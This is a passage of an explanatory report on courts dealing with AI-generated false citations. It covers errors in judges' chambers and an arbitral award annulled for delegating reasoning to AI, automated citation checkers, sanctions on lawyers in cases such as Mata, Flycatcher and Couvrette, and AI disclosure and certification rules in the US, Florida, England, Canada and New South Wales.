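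The Supreme Court set aside the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that AI may have written them. Payne still had no decision on whether she deserved a new trial.

### Errors that begin with the judge

False material can also start inside a judge's chambers. The parties can't check or challenge a judge's draft until it has been issued as a ruling. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings within days of each other.

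Judge Julien Neals (2025) of New Jersey explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*. Chambers policy forbade this, but Neals had only explained it orally. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had identified. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had accused them of making. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and stated that judges had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. Checking that the cited cases existed would have caught none of these errors. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, 22 days after the opinion came out, and Neals withdrew it the next day.

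In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate (2025) reported that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies until the court can hear the case properly. Grassley (2025), in a letter to Wingate, wrote that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. A citation checker would not have flagged these declarations, because it checks a document against published law, not the evidence in the case.

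Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that staff had published these two by mistake before that review. Their accounts fit the evidence, since even a quick comparison with the case file would have shown that some of the people named in Wingate's order were not involved in the case. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case. The copies rule out invented cases and give the judge the text, but someone still has to read it.

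Both judges also took the faulty rulings off the public docket so that no one would rely on them. That reason was sensible, but removing the rulings makes errors by courts harder for outsiders to find and count than errors by lawyers, whose filings usually stay on the record.

### An arbitrator with no appeal court above him

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker in place of a court and usually give up the right to appeal. Centre de Santé Osman, a Quebec care home operator, had a claim against a public health authority that it estimated at about C$1.2 million. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because Osman had raised it too late. When Osman's lawyers looked up his authorities, three citations led to unrelated judgments, according to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*. Those three were the only authorities supporting his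 own reasoning. The other citations in the award were in his summaries of each side's arguments.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, Judge Martin Sheehan (2026) explained that a Quebec court cannot annul an award for an arbitrator's legal errors, even if the result is surprising or legally weak. The losing side therefore argued that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had broken the agreed procedure by handing part of the decision to an AI tool.

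Sheehan accepted that argument and annulled the award in April 2026. He reasoned that the parties had chosen an arbitrator for his own judgment, so they were entitled to have him make the decision and write the reasons. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and help with citations, so long as they keep responsibility for the text. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

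Jeanniot's result may have been right. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the time limit was unlawful, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar limit. But the parties still had to start again, with 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

Only the losing side had a reason to check the award, and it helped them that the errors were crude. Three citations that lead to the wrong cases are good evidence that nobody opened them. If the AI tool had cited real cases but misdescribed them, the award would have looked much more like an ordinary legal mistake, which a Quebec judge has no power to correct.

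### Automated citation checkers

Software can look up every authority in a brief within minutes, including those a person might skip out of boredom or because they assume a colleague has checked them. It is best at checking whether an authority exists, but a careless match can still mislead. UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation number, so a checker has to compare the names as well as the numbers. Lexis is working on labels that distinguish a fictional case from a fictional quotation or holding, which would help readers decide what to check next.

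The accuracy of such software on real filings is less clear. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues contains 1,300 excerpts from briefs, but the researchers planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to find than those AI makes on its own.

An 84% detection rate is more useful to a law clerk screening briefs than to a lawyer drafting one. Suppose a brief contains three false citations and the tool has an independent 84% chance of catching each. It will catch at least one more than 99% of the time, but it will miss at least one about 41% of the time. That makes it a very good way for a clerk to decide which briefs need a full reading. But a lawyer who deletes the flagged citations and files the rest may still be filing a false one. That citation is more likely to be to a real case that doesn't say what the brief claims, which is also the hardest kind of false citation for the opponent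 and the judge to spot.

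## Sanctions: who is punished, how, and whether it deters

When a false citation is found, the judge has to decide who is responsible and how severely to punish them. US judges have mostly used their existing powers against careless or dishonest lawyers, and each power has its own conditions.

### The powers US courts use

Rule 11 is the usual starting point in a federal trial court, because whoever signs a brief certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. An opponent who wants a sanction must first serve a motion on the lawyer, who then has 21 days to withdraw the faulty paper. A judge can also act alone, by issuing an order to show cause. The lawyer can then respond but gets no grace period, so judges in New York's federal courts must find "subjective bad faith" before they punish. Judge Katherine Polk Failla explained in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that a lawyer shows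 bad faith by knowingly making a false statement, or by claiming to know something while aware that they don't.

Rule 11 limits penalties to what is needed to deter a repetition of the conduct. It also forbids judges to fine a represented client for a lawyer's bad legal argument. A law firm normally shares its lawyer's liability, as it did in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

Courts also have an inherent power to control their own proceedings, which doesn't depend on any written rule. A judge generally has to find bad faith to use it, but can then go as far as ending the case. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge used this power against Rudy Renfer, a former federal government lawyer who had filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations.

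A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, makes lawyers personally pay the extra costs and fees they cause when they "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiply proceedings. A single bad brief may not meet that standard. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote that the Fifth Circuit had cancelled an award of about $13,000 under this statute in an earlier case, partly because the false allegations there came to light early.

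Federal appeals courts can discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar" under Rule 46 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Penalties include fines, suspension and disbarment from that court. The courts can also use Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that the judges in *Whiting v. City of Athens* applied Rule 38 because they considered fake citations misconduct in arguing the appeal.

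Few judges have used contempt, an offence against the court's authority, to punish AI errors. A judge can also refer a lawyer to the state licensing authority, which holds its own proceedings and can suspend or revoke the lawyer's licence. Referrals often accompany a modest fine. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claim, $1,000 and sent its order to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

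### From a warning email to a default judgment

*Flycatcher* shows how these powers work in sequence, and how many chances a lawyer may get. A toy company had sued several sellers for trademark infringement and for dealing in stolen goods. On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking Judge Failla to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another seller, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases he cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted. MacMull gave him until the next afternoon to withdraw the brief and tell the judge why.

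Feldman replied that he had lost access to a research database and could not verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check his new draft, and MacMull refused. Feldman then wrote that he had already notified the court. He had not, and on 26 June MacMull told the judge himself.

Failla ordered Feldman to show cause why she should not strike the brief and sanction him under Rule 11. He answered a day late, in a letter that compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. The letter also attributed a sentence to *Mata* that came from a law firm's web article about *Mata*. Failla told him to explain himself at a hearing. Two weeks before the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

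At the hearing in August, Failla put Feldman under oath. Feldman conceded that 14 of the 60 cases in his first brief were fake. He said he had not had time to visit a law library with public access to Westlaw and Lexis, so he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without fully checking it himself. Failla found that many of his other answers made no sense.

Before ending a case as a punishment, judges in that court generally weigh five things: whether the lawyer acted in intentional bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it was part of a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. She relied on Rule 11 and the court's inherent power.

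Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes an October 2026 order in what appears to be the same case. The judge told the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, for their work, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it from him directly.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Lawyers often harm themselves more by how they respond to a discovered error than by the error itself. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, enclosing the fake opinion. His order to show cause had listed the fake citations, the copies of fake opinions and a fraudulent notarisation. According to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases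 Generated by ChatGPT*, he would have imposed no sanction if the lawyers had immediately admitted what they had done. He also counted the publicity they had already suffered as a reason not to go further.

Elrod reasoned similarly in *Fletcher*. Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief challenging a sanctions award against another lawyer at her firm. It contained 16 invented quotations, including a warning to judges against misusing sanctions, and five other serious misstatements. When the Fifth Circuit asked for an explanation, Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The court checked the free databases she named and found nothing that could explain the quotations. It fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that a franker answer would probably have reduced the penalty.

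In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit went furthest in punishing a lack of candour. The lawyer Mike Sethi had signed an asylum brief that cited two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". He later asked to correct these "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, but neither supported his points. At oral argument, his colleague William Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The judges fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the Ninth Circuit for six months. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI. The judges wrote that the penalties were severe because of the repeated lack of candour, and that an early admission might have reduced them.

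Admitting an error does not guarantee leniency, however. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious of a criminal appeal brief because its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", referred to Westlaw's AI product. The brief cited only real authorities, but it contained three false quotations and misrepresented two cases. Steven Howe, the court-appointed defence lawyer, promptly admitted that he had worked on the AI draft for six hours without properly verifying it. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. The judges thanked him for his candour and did not fine him, but they denied him any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

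The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week, *Dec v. Mullin*, and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* reports that a judge found subjective bad faith by a Connecticut lawyer even though he had apologised and promised to change how he checked his work.

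Repeat errors usually bring harsher sanctions, because a lawyer who has been warned can't plausibly claim ignorance. Feldman's new errors after the order to show cause contributed to the default judgment. The Ninth Circuit found the same nonexistent case, "Eduardo v. Garland", in a second asylum brief that Sethi had signed. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge sanctioned Hersh for reckless conduct but did not fine her, writing that he trusted she had learned the importance of candour. She filed the faulty brief in *Fletcher* about three months later.

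The largest penalty came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that fabricated material appeared in three briefs. The plaintiffs' side later deleted it, and Clarke treated the deletion as a cover-up.

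According to Vaquill, $15,500 of the $110,204.38 total was for errors by the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, who owed $500 for each of 15 non-existent cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. The remaining $94,704.38 was the other side's costs and fees, of which Brigandi had to pay 85%. The amounts per error match those that the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had imposed on a lawyer in a separate case. The Fifth Circuit ordered Hersh to pay $2,500, but at $1,000 per invented quotation she would have owed $16,000. Penalties for similar conduct can therefore differ greatly depending on where a lawyer practises.

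Supervising lawyers can also be punished for errors they did not make. In *Couvrette*, Timothy Murphy, the Oregon lawyer who was supposed to take a meaningful part in the case alongside Brigandi, had to pay the remaining 15% of the fees, about $14,200, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court* reports that Murphy had argued that he did not work on the briefs and did not know that local rules required him to review them. In *LNU*, law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments, and Sethi and Rounds admitted that they did not normally check the citations. Their firm banned AI, but the judges gave them no credit for the ban because nobody enforced it by reading the cases.

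Judges also consider what the lawyer has already lost. The judge in *Fivehouse* wrote that Renfer's position of trust and lack of candour would ordinarily have justified a serious sanction, but he had already suffered professionally, so the judge issued only a public reprimand. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented authorities, Judge Aycock barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

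### When the client pays

Harm to a client can increase a lawyer's penalty, but the penalty itself can also harm the client. Affable lost its case because of Feldman. None of the five things Failla listed concerns whether the client knew about the misconduct. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit. To win one, a client typically has to hire another lawyer and prove that competent work would have led to a better result in the first case. Even a client who wins can collect only if the first lawyer has money or insurance.

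US courts have long held clients responsible for their lawyers' conduct. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injury claim after the plaintiff's lawyer missed a conference. The majority reasoned that the plaintiff had freely chosen that lawyer. This reasoning has some merit, because sparing the client shifts some of the harm to an opponent who had even less say in choosing the lawyer. But a client who hires a lawyer to do legal research usually can't tell whether the citations are real.

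Rule 11's protection for clients also has a large gap. In *Couvrette*, Clarke could not fine the plaintiffs for their lawyer's false legal arguments, but he could permanently dismiss their claims, which may have cost them far more than any fine. The dismissal is easier to defend than the sanction in *Flycatcher* because Clarke cited unrebutted evidence that the lead plaintiff had often represented herself in court and had probably used AI to draft the briefs.

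Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to competent counsel at trial and on a first appeal. Oscar Sandoval was appealing his conviction for murdering his wife when his lawyer, Stephen Aarons, filed a brief prepared with ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including two police officers, attributed false testimony to three real people, and misrepresented two earlier decisions.

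In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a client protection fund, and barred him from appearing before it while disciplinary proceedings were pending. It struck the briefs but let the appeal continue and appointed public defenders to start again. The justices found that Aarons had shown "a lack of concern for his client" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). He had not told Sandoval about the false brief or the order to show cause. A judge's warning that a client may lose the case does little to protect the client if it goes only to a lawyer who doesn't pass it on.

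Replacing the lawyer, as the judges in *Farris* and *Withers* did, is usually fairer to an innocent client than ending the case, but it still takes the client's time and costs the opponent money. Failla wrote that she had reviewed her options, and after three faulty filings she evidently had little faith in milder sanctions. Courts elsewhere have also ended cases. In June 2026, Oregon's highest court dismissed a petition in its first ruling on false AI-generated citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

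### England after *Ayinde*

English judges have relied more on professional regulators. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. The first judge made a wasted costs order, requiring her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. English judges can make such an order for improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, without finding bad faith.

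Two senior judges then considered the case together with an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client in the bank case had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. In the June 2025 judgment, Dame Victoria Sharp set out responses ranging from a public admonition to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. The judges found that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not pursue it, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her. They warned that this decision was not a precedent, and they referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

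Sharp also wrote that guidance alone was not enough, and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures. She said judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so. Later in 2025, an immigration tribunal referred another barrister to his regulator for relying on an appeal decision that ChatGPT had invented. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments and found that the problem continued into 2026.

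### Does punishment deter?

Suppose a lawyer working for a flat fee can save $1,500 worth of time by filing an AI-written brief without checking it, and expects a $3,000 fine if a judge finds a false citation. If *p* is the chance of paying the fine, the expected cost of skipping the checks is *p* × $3,000. This is more than the $1,500 saving only if *p* exceeds one half. The table applies the same calculation to some of the penalties above.

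| Penalty | Example | Chance of paying at which skipping stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Hersh in *Fletcher* | 60% |
| $3,000 | Illustration | 50% |
| $5,000 | Aarons in New Mexico | 30% |
| $39,000 | The October 2026 fee award | 4% |
| $96,000 | Brigandi's share in *Couvrette* | 1.6% |

Most lawyers who skip their checks probably face much less than a 50% chance of a fine. The brief has to contain an error, someone has to notice it, and the judge has to impose a fine. At the error rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, about 74% of briefs with 20 citations would contain a false one, so courts would have to catch and fine 68% of those for the overall chance to reach 50%. At the best GPT-4o rate, only 22% of briefs would contain one, and a $3,000 fine would be too small to make checking financially worthwhile even if courts caught every error. Better models therefore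 weaken the financial reason to check, although they also reduce the harm from skipping checks. Judges also often impose no fine. Only about 27% of the US lawyer entries Vaquill examined listed a dollar figure above $1.

Ordinary fines give lawyers a good reason to confirm that their cases exist but a weak one to read them. At the illustrative prices used earlier, looking up 30 cases costs $150 and reading them costs $2,250. A $2,500 fine makes the lookup worthwhile if the chance of paying it is above 6%, but makes the reading worthwhile only above 90%. Judges are also least likely to catch misdescribed cases, which lawyers would find by reading. Oregon's higher charge for invented quotations partly corrects the weak incentive to read.

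Fee awards have an advantage over fines paid to the court: opponents who expect to recover the cost of checking doubtful citations have more reason to do it, so any lawyer who files false ones is more likely to be caught. This only works if the offending lawyer pays, and in the New York case the lawyers who were awarded fees had to go back to the judge to collect them.

Lawyers also risk more than a fine. If a six-month suspension costs a lawyer $50,000 in work, a 4% chance of it outweighs the $1,500 saved by skipping the checks. The Ninth Circuit made Sethi and Rounds send its order to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judge in every pending case, which could hurt their practice far more than losing $2,500. Many lawyers who bill by the hour are also paid for checking, so they gain less by skipping it, unless the client objects to the bill.

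These calculations hold only if the lawyer knows there is a risk. Aarons told the New Mexico justices that he had expected ChatGPT to produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". One justice answered, "My 13-year-old nephew knows about hallucinations." A lawyer who believes the output is reliable will not weigh any fine, however large, against the time saved. For such lawyers, a sanction helps mainly by making it known that the tools invent things, and three years of publicity since *Mata* had evidently not reached all of them.

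The rising number of cases does not by itself show that sanctions fail to deter. US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database have risen every year since 2023, and Elrod, who counted 239 such cases in February 2026, wrote of a problem "that is getting worse—not better". But lawyers also used AI far more in 2026 than in 2023, and judges had learned what to look for. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while false citations grew fivefold, the risk per filing would have halved. Decisions also lag behind conduct. Elrod's February ruling concerned a brief from the previous September, so any change in lawyers' behavior after the ruling would affect the count only later. The database also leaves out lawyers who were deterred, such as those who read about *Mata* and then looked up the cases they cited.

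The quarterly decline during 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions work either, since better models and delays in adding cases to the database could explain it. A stronger test would compare random samples of filings from similar courts before and after one of them began imposing heavier penalties. On current evidence, sanctions probably make informed lawyers with established practices more careful, but they clearly do not stop lawyers who misunderstand the tools or are already ignoring a judge's orders.

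Each of these penalties depends on the offender having money, a licence or a reputation to lose, and a chatbot has none of these. In *LNU*, the unlicensed graduates who drafted the briefs probably used AI, but the judges punished the two lawyers. They reasoned that a person breaches the rules by signing and filing a brief, however it was written. That works when the signer is a lawyer whose livelihood depends on the court's trust, but a self-represented litigant has no licence to suspend and may have no money to pay a fine.

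## Rules on disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy

Sanctions come after a false citation has wasted somebody's time and money. Since 2023, many judges have also tried to prevent these errors by requiring filers to include a statement about AI. Some have used standing orders, which are a judge's general instructions for all of their cases, and others have made rules for a whole district, state or country. A disclosure rule requires filers to say whether they used AI, and a certification rule requires them to declare that someone has checked the filing's contents. Judges often combine the two, and some also prohibit the use of AI in certain documents.

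### Disclosing that AI was used

One of the simplest rules, from the federal trial court for northern Texas, requires anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page under a set heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI wrote. The Civil Justice Council (2026), which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, quoted the rule in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*.

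A line disclosing AI use takes a few seconds to add. It shows the judge that a model wrote some of the text, but not whether anyone checked it. It could still help a clerk or an opponent decide which briefs to check first, if the filers most likely to make mistakes are willing to disclose.

Disclosure can lead a clerk to check the wrong briefs. Suppose lawyers used AI to write 400 of the 1,000 briefs a court receives, and the other 600 contain no false citations. Careful lawyers filed 300 of the 400, and 2% of theirs contain a false citation. Careless lawyers filed the other 100, and 40% of theirs contain one. If every careful lawyer discloses and no careless one does, six of the 300 briefs with disclosures contain a false citation (2%), compared with 40 of the 700 without (5.7%). A clerk who checked only the briefs with disclosures would be checking the group with the lower error rate, though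 real filers don't divide so neatly.

Judges can rarely prove that someone has broken a disclosure rule. In *United States v. Farris*, a file name revealed the use of an AI tool. More often, the first sign is a false citation, which already gives the judge grounds for a sanction.

### Naming the tool and the passages

Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, of the federal trial court for eastern Pennsylvania, requires much more. Under his May 2025 order, filers who use generative AI must identify "precisely" which portions of the filing it generated, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record.

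A clerk can use those details to decide where to start reading, but they are hard to keep track of. A lawyer might ask a model for a paragraph, rewrite half of it, then have the model shorten the result. By the end, nobody can say which words the AI generated. The safest course is to declare that AI helped with the whole document, but then the clerk has no idea where to look. A lawyer who would rather disclose nothing can reword the model's text and decide that it no longer counts as AI-generated.

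Naming the tool is also of limited use, because even products sold to lawyers produce false citations. The Civil Justice Council worried that naming a tool might appear to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

Explaining how a lawyer used AI can also reveal strategy. US courts generally protect a lawyer's "work product", the notes and research prepared for a case, from the other side. If a lawyer asked a chatbot to find the weakest point in the client's argument, even a short description of that request could help the opponent. The northern Texas rule mostly avoids this problem because it requires only one line of disclosure unless the judge asks for more.

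### Certifying that someone checked

Certification is more useful to a judge than disclosure because it concerns whether anyone checked the authorities, though its usefulness depends on the wording. Since June 2026, everyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts has promised that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". In New South Wales, an author who uses AI for written submissions must verify in the text that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings.

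The difference between the New South Wales and Florida wording would have mattered for the Georgia divorce brief in *Shahid v. Esaam*, where seven of the 15 cases did not exist and four more were real but irrelevant. The New South Wales wording covers all 11. Florida's clearly covers the seven nonexistent cases, but a lawyer could argue that a real case with the right name and page number is "accurately cited" even if it is irrelevant. Neither clearly covers citing a case that a later court has overruled, an error that Rodriguez (2026) lists among the hallmarks of AI use.

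A lawyer can paste the same certificate of accuracy into every brief without doing the checking that an honest certificate requires. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both local counsel allowed their signatures to go on filings whose citations they had not checked, and having to include a certificate might not have stopped them.

A false certificate makes a lawyer easier to punish. Someone who certifies that they checked every case when they didn't has knowingly told the court something untrue. That can establish the bad faith that some judges must find before they impose sanctions on their own initiative.

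### Supplying the authorities

Filers can also make checking easier by supplying copies of the cases they cite. Rule 32.1 of the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*, which predates generative AI, requires a party who cites a federal decision missing from public databases to file a copy. A court could extend that requirement to every authority, or require a link to each one. If each link took a minute to add, a drafter would spend half an hour linking 30 authorities, and the co-signing lawyer, the opponent and the clerk would each save about as much time.

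A link is better evidence that a cited case exists than a copy of the opinion, because a page on a court's own website or in an established database is much harder to fake. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed fake copies as well as fake citations. However, a link to a subscription service is useless to a reader without an account. Links also help readers find a quotation faster, but they don't reduce the time it takes to read the opinion.

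### Keeping AI out of some documents

New South Wales requires an affidavit or witness statement to include a declaration that AI did not generate its content, because a witness's evidence, unlike a legal argument, is useful only if it reflects what the witness remembers. A model that turns "I think he was annoyed" into "he was visibly furious" has changed the evidence. In exceptional cases, a party can ask for permission to use AI to prepare an attached exhibit.

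Such a rule makes lawyers' work somewhat less convenient, and opponents will struggle to detect a breach because no database shows which words a witness would have chosen. The Civil Justice Council pointed out that misleading statements could go undetected unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses. Cross-examination is another check, since a witness may be unable to explain wording that came from a machine.

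### From Judge Starr's order to Florida's rule

Judge Brantley Starr of northern Texas issued one of the first AI standing orders in May 2023, days after the fake cases in *Mata* became national news. He required lawyers and self-represented litigants to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case, promising either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr explained that these systems make up quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath. Because filers made the promise before they had written anything, it was more useful as a warning than as evidence that anyone had checked a particular brief.

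In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed adding a similar choice to the certificate that accompanies each brief. Lawyers objected, and in June 2024 the judges decided not to adopt a special rule. They reminded lawyers that existing rules required them to check their filings, and warned that using AI would not excuse misconduct. Those rules were enough for the court to fine Heather Hersh in 2026 over a faulty brief. But neither the rules nor an earlier sanction had stopped her from filing it, so a box to tick might not have stopped her either.

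In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion is advisory and applies lawyers' existing duties to these tools. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything, the lawyer must review the output and correct false citations, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority. Lawyers may charge clients for time spent reviewing AI output, but not for the hours the AI saved.

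By 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted their own disclosure and certification orders. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) called the orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. On 28 May, in case SC2026-0673, it amended Rule 2.515 to add the statewide promise about authorities, which applies to lawyers and self-represented litigants. A separate order the same day barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) withdrew its order four days later.

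Florida's new clause on authorities does not mention AI, so nobody has to define the term or prove that a filer used it. That would have helped in the Nebraska criminal appeal where the court did not establish the source of two fictitious cases. The clause is also unusually strict. Signers certify that a filing has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief, but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. On its face, the rule means judges could, at their discretion, sanction an honest mistake with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

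The day after Florida's decision, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in the state, suggested a similar addition to Rule 11. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) hoped it would prevent more standing orders by judges who see a gap in the rule. Moseley (2025), in *Proposed Rule*, had earlier asked for Rule 11 to exclude AI. Anyone can submit a suggestion, and turning one into a federal rule usually takes two or three years. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2026), which would have to draft the change, had just reported on its work in early May. Neither its recommended amendments nor its continuing projects covered AI-assisted filings.

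In April 2026, Connecticut's attorney rules committee proposed requiring lawyers to verify all AI citations, with penalties that could end a case (Sawicki, 2026, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*). The Tenth Circuit's November requirement of human review closely resembles the proposal the Fifth Circuit had dropped.

### How many courts have rules

There appears to be no official count of these rules in late 2026, and any total would depend on what it included. The federal court for southern Texas has issued a warning, the northern Texas court requires disclosure, and Judge Arteaga's order covers only his own cases. Barksdale referred to two standing orders in one Florida district. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Judge Leonie Brinkema confirmed that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, will not issue AI-specific standing orders. The number of rules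 can also fall, as it did in Florida when one rule replaced several.

In Australia, the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026), current to 14 May, lists at least six New South Wales courts and tribunals with AI protocols. Queensland's Supreme Court has a direction on the accuracy of references, and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists four other courts and tribunals that adopted it. In April 2026, the Federal Court of Australia issued a note that covers disclosure of AI use, according to *GenAI* (2026). Victoria's Supreme Court issued its own rules in May, and lawyers who cite unverified AI output may face sanctions, according to Carolino's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (2026).

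A lawyer who works in several courts therefore has to look up each court's AI rule and recheck it later, because courts keep revising their rules. For example, the federal court for eastern Texas announced plans to amend its rule, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

### England, Canada and New South Wales

| | Written arguments | Witness statements | Expert reports |
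|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (recommended, October 2026) | A lawyer takes responsibility; no general AI declaration | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance | Expert declares AI use that affected the substance |
| Federal Court of Canada (May 2024 notice) | Filer declares AI-generated content in the first paragraph | Same declaration | Covered by a separate code for experts |
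| New South Wales (January 2025 practice note) | Author who used AI verifies the citations in the text | Statement declares that AI did not generate its content | Limits on AI use |

Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in October 2025 says that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not disclose it, although this depends on context. In its 2026 consultation, the Civil Justice Council proposed a similar approach to written arguments, provided a named lawyer takes responsibility for each document. Witness statements caused more concern because some respondents feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026).

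The Council kept this distinction in its final report, published in October. It rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools, as Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) reports. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The original proposal would have had lawyers make that declaration for trial statements. Experts may use AI, but they would have to give enough detail for opponents and the court to test their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The consultation paper cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role.

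The committee that writes England's civil rules has not yet turned these recommendations into a practice direction. One judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about their AI use (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

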